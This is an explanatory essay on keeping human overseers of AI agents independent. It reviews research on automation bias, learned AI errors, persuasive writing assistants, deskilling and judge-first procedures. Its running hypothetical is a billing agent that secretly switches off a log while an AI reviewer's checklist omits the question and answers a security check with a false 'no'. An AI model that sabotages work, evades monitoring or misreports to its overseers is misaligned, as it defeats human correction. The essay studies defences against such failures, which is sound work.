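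In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code. Contractors then edited its comments into reviews, which were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, and that the company had begun work on adding such critics to its process for rating training data.

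But the contractors' reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. People often deleted its comments and rarely added any, so they were better at removing false alarms than at finding what it had missed. McAleese and colleagues also warn that AI critics could remove some human biases from the ratings but add new, consistent ones. Training on such ratings could make a model worse, because errors that all the raters share don't average out.

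### Noticing an error without changing the score

People may notice that an AI is wrong and still do little about it. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw an AI's scores and its reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with errors of at least two points, and 26 of these errors were suitable for analysis. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

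Experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off. But noticing an error made little difference to whether they revised their ratings. They revised 21% of ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score.

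In this study, experts who changed nothing usually did no harm, because their own earlier ratings stayed in place. If the form had started with the AI's score filled in, the same reluctance to make changes would have left the planted error there. Gemini's breakdowns were the default in Shi and colleagues' study, so anyone who changed nothing accepted its answers.

Seeing the AI's scores may also have helped the experts. On items without planted errors, their average distance from the reference rating fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, a researcher who had seen the AI's comments set the reference ratings. When the references were based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was just 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since no group rated the videos twice without AI. But in at least one case, the AI flagged that a video placed the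 copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, an error all 12 experts had missed.

### What separates the successes from the failures

AI help seems to work best when people can check the AI's claim against something definite. A law student can read the quoted line and see whether it gives the date of the last payment, and a programmer can look at the line of code that CriticGPT flags. But there is no such line to check for Sonnet's claim that a report was meant to obscure the truth. Jain and colleagues likewise found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

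Explanations alone don't reliably make an answer easy to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people recovered best from an AI's errors on questions from the American law school admission test when they saw its explanations. In another experiment in the paper, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Readers may be able to spot the flaw in a written argument when the question tests logic, but on other questions the argument can just make the answer sound better.

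The kind of error also matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to choose the right legal provision, and an AI sometimes suggested a wrong one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times higher when the wrong suggestion was far off than when it was a near miss. They did 28 points better on the AI's errors with an assistant designed to help them evaluate the options than with a conventional explanation of the AI's choice. Sabotage designed to avoid detection is likely to resemble the near misses.

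The successes also differ from Shi et al.'s study in what they measured. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. counted the faults that people found with an AI's help, including many that the AI had pointed out, but did not separately count the faults that the AI missed and people would have found alone. Critiques could therefore raise the total number of faults found while lowering the correction rate.

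None of the successes shows that people stay independent when an AI decides which questions to ask. In the court study, lawyers and court staff wrote the list of requirements, and students with and without the AI used the same list. In Dong and colleagues' study, the researchers chose the ten criteria. A court's list can be complete because the law defines what the creditor must prove. An overseer looking for sabotage has no such list. An AI that chooses the questions and quotes the record accurately for each one could make the overseer faster and more accurate on those questions without bringing up the missing log.

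## What stays with people after the AI is taken away

In most of the experiments so far, people answered with the AI's help in front of them. Overseers who use AI every day may also form habits that persist when they work without it. Carry-over is an effect of working with an AI that remains after the AI is gone.

A drop in performance after the AI is taken away may reflect the loss of a useful tool rather than carry-over. For example, an overseer who finds 90% of faults with an AI and 70% without it may have found 70% before the AI arrived. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers should be compared with people who have a different history, such as the same months of work without the AI. Comparing overseers with their own past is not enough, because practice would have changed them anyway.

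### Repeating an AI's error without the AI

The clearest demonstration of carry-over is *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and judged whether each patient had a made-up disease. In one version of the task, a patient was ill if more than half of the cells were dark. (The other version swapped the colours.) Some participants also saw an AI's verdict, which was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, which had 40% dark cells. In the second experiment, 199 people then judged 25 more images without the AI.

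People who had worked with the AI got 18% of the new 40%-dark images wrong, compared with 5% for people who had worked alone throughout. In the third experiment, people got 37% wrong with the AI and still got 33% wrong after it was removed. A group that had not yet worked with the AI got 7% wrong.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start paying attention again, or may have learned the AI's rule. The results fit the second explanation better, because the same people misclassified only 1% to 2% of the images with 60% dark cells, which were just as close to the dividing line.

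The AI in effect put the dividing line somewhere between 30% and 40% dark cells instead of at 50%. Someone who had adopted that line would call an evenly split image ill, although neither the instructions nor the AI had covered such images. Of five evenly split images, participants who had worked with the AI called an average of 2.91 ill in the second experiment and 3.72 in the third, compared with 2.15 and 2.65 for those who had not. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this, since 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed some.

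Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Vicente and colleagues with an even larger gap. Without the AI, people who had trained with it got 26% of the critical images wrong, compared with 1% for a control group. The AI-trained group also made slightly fewer errors on the other images. A shift in where they drew the line between image categories could explain both results.

Vicente and Matute write that an AI's bias can influence people in the long term, but their participants moved straight from one phase to the next. The experiments therefore show only that people can still repeat an AI's error minutes after its advice stops.

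A warning may weaken the effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), some participants read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often the 243 participants in the last experiment misjudged the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
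| Had the AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The difference between the warned and unwarned groups could be due to chance. Vicente and Matute stress that in the second phase the warned group did not differ significantly from people who never had the AI, but its error rate was still more than twice theirs (15% versus 6%). The result was clearer in an earlier experiment with 198 people, where the warned group got about 14% wrong after the AI was gone and the unwarned group about 28%. But the warning made no detectable difference to how people judged the evenly split images.

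### Small biases that grow

The researchers in these experiments had built a large bias into the AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether an AI could amplify a slight human bias. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. An AI trained on these answers called 65% of new sets sad.

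New participants then worked with this AI. They first judged each set themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Their first answers gradually became more biased too.

The AI enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When an AI can't predict people's answers from the faces, it makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the AI on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it labelled every set of faces "sad". When they trained it on accurate answers with the same percentage of "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. Overseers are also likely to be inconsistent on difficult records, so an AI trained on their judgements could exaggerate a slight shared tendency to call such records safe.

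The experiment covered only part of the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot did not train another AI on the second group's answers, so it is only a prediction that the bias would keep growing.

They also varied whose answers people saw and whose answers people thought they were seeing, with 50 people in each group.

| Whose answers people saw | What people were told | Called sad at the start | Called sad at the end |
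|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's | An AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| An AI's | Another person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people's | Other people's | No detectable change (51.5% on average) | No detectable change (51.5% on average) |

Both the answers and their label affected how biased people became. The human partners called about 55% of the sets sad, so there was less bias to learn from them than from the AI. People also became more biased when they saw similar human answers but believed they came from an AI.

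People can learn good judgement in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, again before seeing the AI's estimate. With an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With an AI that overestimated by 25 points, their estimates rose by about two points. They thought the accurate AI had influenced them more, but both had influenced them about equally. An overseer who feels that an AI has taught them something useful may be right, but the feeling is poor evidence that they haven't learned its errors too.

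The AI was still part of the session in these tasks, but Glickman and Sharot also measured an after-effect in an experiment with 100 people. Some of them saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, about 85% of which showed White men. After the pictures were gone, these people chose White men as most likely to be financial managers more often than before.

### Opinions and topics from writing assistants

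Overseers also write reports, often with an AI that suggests how to continue a sentence. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in the posts and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

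*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to influence people more than reading the same arguments.

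The roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text also shifted their views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

In the second experiment, the researchers had measured people's opinions weeks earlier. They warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others about it right afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift.

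Warnings may have worked better with the cell images because people had a definite rule to return to. Writers have no such rule for deciding what to think about school tests. Overseers face both situations. They can check whether an agent switched off a log, but deciding whether the agent had an innocent reason is closer to forming an opinion.

A writer who changes their opinion about school tests may have met a good argument. The effect on which topics people write about is more relevant to frames. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, and writers often began to judge them before they had finished thinking of their own ideas. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the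 essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could edit everything.

This is the closest evidence that people adopt an AI's choice of what matters. An overseer who drafted a report on the billing program this way could end up writing about tests and old invoices while feeling they had freely chosen every sentence. But Bhat and colleagues studied single sessions with the assistant switched on, so they did not test whether writers would choose the same topics a week later without it.

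### Losing a skill

People can also get worse at a task because they no longer practise it, which researchers call deskilling. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopies (bowel examinations) detected fewer adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) when they worked without it. Their situation is closer to an overseer's than that of people doing a short online task, because they were professionals who had used the AI in their ordinary work.

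The study was observational, so something other than deskilling could explain the lower detection rate. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. A heavier workload could also have lowered the rate. To separate these causes from deskilling, researchers would need to compare the doctors with similar doctors who had no AI over the same period, and ideally assign the AI at random.

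Controlled studies have mostly tested whether people learn less when they use AI, rather than whether they lose skills they already have. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school mathematics classes an unrestricted chatbot and others a version designed as a tutor. The chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 14 points out of 100, and the tutor raised them by 36. Minutes later, all the students took an exam without AI. Students who had practised without AI scored five points higher than the chatbot group and about the same as the tutor group.

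The five-point drop is less certain than it first appeared. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to the small number of classes, 44 in all, and found that the true effect could plausibly lie between a loss of 12 points and a gain of 1.5. Six of the 13 chatbot classes also had teachers with no class in another group, which makes it hard to separate the teacher's effect from the chatbot's. The gains during practice remained in the reanalysis, so the study still shows that a large gain with AI need not bring a detectable gain without it.

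In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. But people chose whether to ask, and slow learners may have asked more often. The researchers also varied the cost of asking, and people asked more when it was lower. Comparing everyone offered help at a low cost with everyone offered it at a high cost would give stronger evidence, because the researchers set the cost.

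AI help can also leave people better off. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe work by Lira and colleagues (2025) in which people wrote better without AI after practising with it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated over time depending on how they used AI feedback. Whether people keep doing the thinking themselves seems to matter a great deal.

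### Why a lost skill is not an acquired frame

Losing a skill makes an overseer less able to check an AI's work, while adopting a frame changes what the overseer thinks to check. Suppose an overseer of the billing program has let an AI read its configuration files for a year and can no longer read them alone. This overseer can't tell whether the agent switched off a log, but probably realizes this and can ask a colleague. Another overseer can still read the files easily but has come to think of a review as eight questions about software quality, and so never opens them and sees no reason to ask anyone.

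An ordinary skills test would identify only the first of these overseers, because people taking it don't have to think of the questions themselves. Students taking the mathematics exam knew which problems to solve, and a doctor performing a colonoscopy knows to look for adenomas. An overseer who has stopped asking about logs could still get full marks on a test of reading them.

Practice without AI may not be enough either. An overseer who practises by answering the AI's eight questions by hand will get better at answering them, but may become even more used to asking only those eight.

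The carry-over in Vicente and Matute's experiments falls between these cases. People still asked whether the patient was ill and could still see the cells, but they had changed the point at which they judged a patient to be ill.

### What nobody has tested over months

No published study seems to have followed people for weeks or months while they used AI to break problems down, then tested which questions they ask without it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session. The longer ones track how much people rely on the AI, not whether they can still reason independently.

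One longitudinal project does examine how people organise their problem solving. For its third wave, reported in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 23 people at a German university campus. Nine described thinking about the problem first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT, and then working further on the result. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a small group's description of its own habits. People who think first could still be thinking in categories they picked up from earlier AI sessions.

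Some evidence suggests that a single conversation with an AI can affect people for months. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026) with 375 people who had strong misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that tried to correct it, some read a textbook correction, and some talked to an AI about something neutral. Two months later, the people who had received either correction still held more accurate beliefs than the neutral group. The effect was beneficial and limited to one specific belief, so it shows only that influence can last this long, not that habits of asking questions do.

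If an AI's frame does last, overseers who use the same AI may also become more alike. Suppose two overseers each miss 30% of sabotaged records. Both will miss 9% if their misses are independent, but about 17% if the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.4. Together they would then let through nearly twice as much sabotage as a company would expect if it assumed their misses were independent.

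The evidence for such convergence is indirect. In Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues' experiment, designers who used an image generator had less varied ideas, and in Bhat and colleagues' study, writers took up topics from their assistant. Both effects appeared while people had access to the AI. It is unknown whether people's own questions grow more alike over months.

### An experiment that would test it

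A direct test would randomly assign new overseers to work for several months with different lists of questions. One group would use lists made by an AI, and another would write its own. A third would use lists written by other people, because any ready-made list might have the same effect as one made by an AI. An AI would answer the questions in all three groups, so only the origin of the questions would differ.

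Before the study starts, the researchers would run the AI on several hundred old records and sort its questions into categories. They could then build test records with some faults inside those categories and others outside them. Everyone would take a test without the AI or the list at the start, after four months, and two months after that. They would be tested only three times because more frequent tests could teach people to look beyond their usual questions.

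After each verdict, the overseer would receive the question that leads to the fault, such as whether the agent switched off any logs, and look again. Supplying the missing question serves the same purpose as moving the bishop in the chess experiments. The table shows the results expected from different kinds of carry-over, compared with the group that wrote its own lists.

| What the AI's lists left behind | Faults inside the AI's categories | Faults outside them | After receiving the question |
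|---|---|---|---|
| A lost skill | Finds fewer | Finds fewer | Still misses many |
| An acquired frame | Finds as many or more | Finds fewer | Finds most of them |
| Nothing | Finds as many | Finds as many | Finds as many |

The overseers would also write down their questions before opening each test record. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) similarly recommends recording whether people keep defining problems themselves, and it recommends giving them occasional tasks without AI. Comparing the questions within each group would show whether overseers who had used the same AI had become more alike in what they ask.

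In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose dividing the change in a person's unaided performance by the time between tests, a measure they have tried only in simulations. Suppose that over four months the group with AI-made lists goes from finding 60% of the outside faults to 56%, while the group with its own lists improves from 60% to 64%. The first group's performance falls by one percentage point a month, but the loss from the AI-made lists is two points a month, because that group also missed the second group's improvement.

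The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Suppose overseers' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each test has 20 records with outside faults. The researchers would need just over 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. Some people would leave within six months, so the study would have to start with more.

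## Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Companies can try to protect their overseers' judgement without waiting for such an experiment. They can start by having the overseer record a verdict before seeing the AI's, with the option to revise it afterwards. In the version of the billing case with a ninth question, the overseer would have to find out whether any security setting had changed, and write down an answer, before seeing the AI's false "no".

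Judging before seeing the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they rely on advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such procedures come from fields like aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

An overseer who judges first records an initial verdict and later gives a final answer. The AI's verdict can't have influenced the initial one, because the overseer had not seen it yet, but it can still influence the final answer. The overseer may drop a correct verdict on seeing that the AI disagrees.

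### Three ways to make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

In one forcing design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table combines the results for each type of design.

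| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, people who saw them immediately answered fewer questions correctly than people without AI. Cognitive forcing closed nearly half of that gap. But people given cognitive forcing still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, so they were still relying on it too much.

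Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain when it was wrong. An overseer might welcome this tradeoff, because missed sabotage can do serious harm.

The study is weaker evidence for judging first than for forcing designs in general, because only one of its three designs required people to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found no detectable differences between the three designs, but each probably had fewer than 50 participants.

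Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing helped some people more than others. Among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, it reduced the share who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think hard. However, the share who picked the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in the two groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The difference in benefit between the groups was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement.

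People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company can require its overseers to use an unpopular procedure, but it can't easily stop them from typing a careless first verdict just to see the AI's answer.

### Experts who kept their first answers

Professionals may hold on to a first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates along with the X-ray. The other eight made diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the estimates.

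The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates from the start reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. The flags can't explain much of this smaller jump, because the judge-first group hardly changed anything after seeing them. The effect of the flags on the other group is therefore probably closer to 13 points, the difference between the two jumps, than to 28.

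The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% versus 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

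The AI's flags had little influence on whether radiologists reported findings that needed immediate treatment. Radiologists reported 67% of these findings when they saw the flag from the start and 65% when they judged first. For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Experts may already check for the most serious problems themselves.

The judge-first group kept their own answers but got less from the AI, which they found useful on 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% for the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on a finding they had reported but the AI had not flagged (6% of cases versus 11%). An independent first judgment is most valuable when it leads someone to investigate a disagreement, and this group seems to have done so less often.

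The form may have made the first answers look more deliberate than they were. It marked every finding "no" by default, so a radiologist who had not considered a finding would still have recorded an answer for it. An overseer's form should start with no answers filled in.

### First answers that did not last

People in another study gave up their first answers more readily. In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the last.

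In that last case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's verdict before giving their own. But when the judge-first group then saw the AI's verdict and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% chose the right answer. The figure for the other group at that step was 34%, and the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. When they could see the AI's verdict, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the other group answered all three correctly.

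Few people adopted the wrong verdict. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who judged first did so, while 32 settled on "medium". An overseer could similarly write "sabotage" first and then settle on "unclear", so it matters a great deal whether the company investigates unclear cases.

The forms may partly explain why the radiologists kept their answers and these participants did not. A radiologist's own diagnosis stood unless the radiologist changed it. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's verdict, a format modeled on the system that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Officials who use that system disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The participants were also not legal experts, and each judged only a few cases.

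A plausible breakdown can also lead people to abandon their first judgement, as some did in He and colleagues' study of factual claims. Even then, the first judgement stays on record. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 49 of the 74 people had recorded the right verdict, and at least 17 of them later gave it up. A third person who had both verdicts could investigate these disagreements, as Agudo and colleagues recommend, but might not know about them from the final answers alone.

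### The heart-sound trial

Judging first did not protect doctors' final answers in a randomised trial. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Half of them saw the AI's recommendation before each recording. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise.

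The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the trial, its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and then 0%. For the last ten, the researchers paired the audio with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. On these recordings, the doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time.

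Weak unaided skill can't be the full explanation. The judge-first group's first answers did not become detectably less accurate over the trial. After the first ten recordings, accuracy with the AI's help was lower than the accuracy of these first answers, so doctors must have given up some correct answers. Adjusting for experience and self-rated skill did not change the results.

The doctors may have doubted themselves more than the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell, although their accuracy did not. This confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed the decline.

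Following the AI would have made sense if its advertised accuracy had been correct. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one who is right are

(0.96 × 0.20) : (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 : 1

If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the odds become 1:4, and the doctor should keep the first answer. Judging first shows people that they disagree with the AI, but not how accurate the AI currently is. An overseer with an outdated idea of its accuracy can therefore think carefully, record the right verdict, and still have what looks like a good reason to drop it.

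This doesn't explain why the doctors who judged first did worse than the others on the last recordings. Chance might explain it, because there were only 24 doctors in each group and their scores varied widely. Based on the published figures, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points in favour of seeing the AI first to two points in favour of judging first. Schlicker and colleagues found that the groups' scores changed differently over the trial (p = 0.037), but found no overall difference between the groups. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that judging first did not help when the AI failed completely, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

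The AI's accuracy also fell unusually abruptly, from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings. An AI that is nearly always right and occasionally misses sabotage is a very different case. The mismatched pictures could also have affected the groups differently. Doctors who judged first had to make sense of conflicting signals by themselves, and may then have welcomed a recommendation that seemed to resolve them. Schlicker and colleagues could not separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors.

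Earlier experiments on final answers also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen (2019), in which judging first slightly improved predictions, and one of their own from 2021, in which it made no detectable difference.

### What forensic examiners do with a first judgement

A forensic examiner who has seen a suspect's fingerprint may start to find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner therefore records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. An expanded version orders all the relevant information, and *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For an overseer, this would mean reading the agent's raw record before any AI summary of it.

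An earlier version of the method let examiners change their first analysis freely as long as they documented the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) points out that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but does not prevent it. Its proposals include limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It also suggests that examiners record their confidence in each judgement, because changing a tentative judgement is easy to justify, while changing a confident one could require blind review by another examiner.

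A company could adopt the same rule for overseers. An overseer who was confident that a record contained sabotage could not withdraw the alarm on their own after reading the AI's explanation. This would preserve some correct verdicts of the kind that people gave up in the experiments, but it would also mean spending more time on false alarms.

The case for the method rests mostly on past errors. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory later emphasized a linear approach more, partly because investigators had found circular reasoning in the case. Dror and colleagues also cite an FBI study in which, for one wrong identification, the examiner substantially changed the first analysis after seeing the comparison print.

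There seems to be no published trial of the sequence itself, and the related evidence is mixed. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, varied how much case information fingerprint experts and students received, and found no effect of withholding it. Withholding information is a different remedy from the sequence, which also covers information that examiners need and controls when they see it.

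In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a simulation of police face searches, people thought a face looked more like the culprit's when they read that the technology had scored it as a close match, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. The study gives better evidence that an AI's answer sways people's judgment than that judging before seeing the answer prevents this.

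### Writing the questions first

An overseer can take a few minutes to write a list of questions before seeing the AI's answer. A fingerprint examiner can go further and study the whole print before seeing the suspect's, but an overseer can't spend 33 hours on a record before getting any help.

In the billing case, suppose the overseer reads the agent's assignment and a description of the systems it could use, but not the AI's breakdown. The overseer then writes six questions:

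- Does the new feature work?
- Do the tests pass?
- Did the agent open or change customers' payment details?
- Did it change any permissions, logs or alerts?
- Did it send any data outside the company?
- Did it do anything that the assignment did not require?

The overseer now compares this list with the AI's eight questions. Two questions appear on both lists, six only on the AI's and four only on the overseer's. The AI's list adds some useful points, such as the software licences, which the overseer had forgotten. The overseer's list adds the question about logs, which leads to action 1,312. The combined list has 12 questions, and an AI can still help answer them.

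The rule about adding but not deleting would be useful here, since the overseer could adopt any of the AI's questions but could not drop their own just because they were missing from the AI's list. The overseer should also combine the lists personally, because an AI might fold the question about logs into a vaguer one about whether the program still runs properly.

There is some reason to expect this to work, because a list written beforehand gives the overseer something to compare the AI's list with. The mechanics in the fault-tree study had no such list. Writing one also takes far less work than checking every answer.

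But no published study seems to have tested this. In the closest experiments, people saw the AI's version first. Xu and colleagues gave people subtasks the AI had already chosen. Participants in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) edited an AI's plan without AI help and could add missing steps, but they started from that plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also applied its forcing steps after people had seen an AI's plan. A direct test would randomly assign overseers to write their questions before or after seeing the AI's list, and count how often they ask about a planted fault that the list omits.

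Writing the questions first would help much less if the overseer had already adopted the AI's habits. Suppose the AI's list omits the decisive question for 20% of sabotaged records, and the overseer's list omits it for 50%. If these omissions are unrelated, both lists omit the question for 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%, of the records, so adding the overseer's list halves the number of gaps. But if the overseer's list still omits the question for 50% of the records, including every record where the AI's list omits it, the combined list has gaps for the same 20% as the AI's list alone.

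This could happen through carry-over if the overseer has learned from months of AI-made lists what a review normally covers. In the billing case, such an overseer might work without the AI and write questions about the feature, the tests, the program's speed and the old invoices. The AI's list would then seem to confirm the overseer's, even though the overseer had learned those questions from the AI. To check for carry-over, the company would need lists from people who had not worked with the AI.

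## Showing evidence or opposing arguments instead of a verdict

Writing the questions first takes effort, and it may not help an overseer who already thinks in the AI's categories. A company can also have the AI present the evidence it found without a verdict, argue for both possible verdicts, or object to whatever the overseer decides. Each option gives the overseer material to weigh, but the AI still chooses that material.

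### One fact-check shown in ten ways

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied how much of an AI's work people saw. They had trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check single sentences for accuracy in five steps.

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant quotes, which had to match the search results word for word.
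4. It explained whether the evidence supported each claim and gave a verdict on the claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim did.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the most common verdict as its answer. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave this verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then judged sentences the AI was unsure about. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output. Everyone could search the web. The table covers most of the groups and the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about.

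| What people saw | Right overall | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those, plus claims and reasoning without verdicts | No detectable change | Higher | No detectable change |
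| Overall verdict only | No detectable change | Higher | No detectable change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No detectable change | Higher | Lower |
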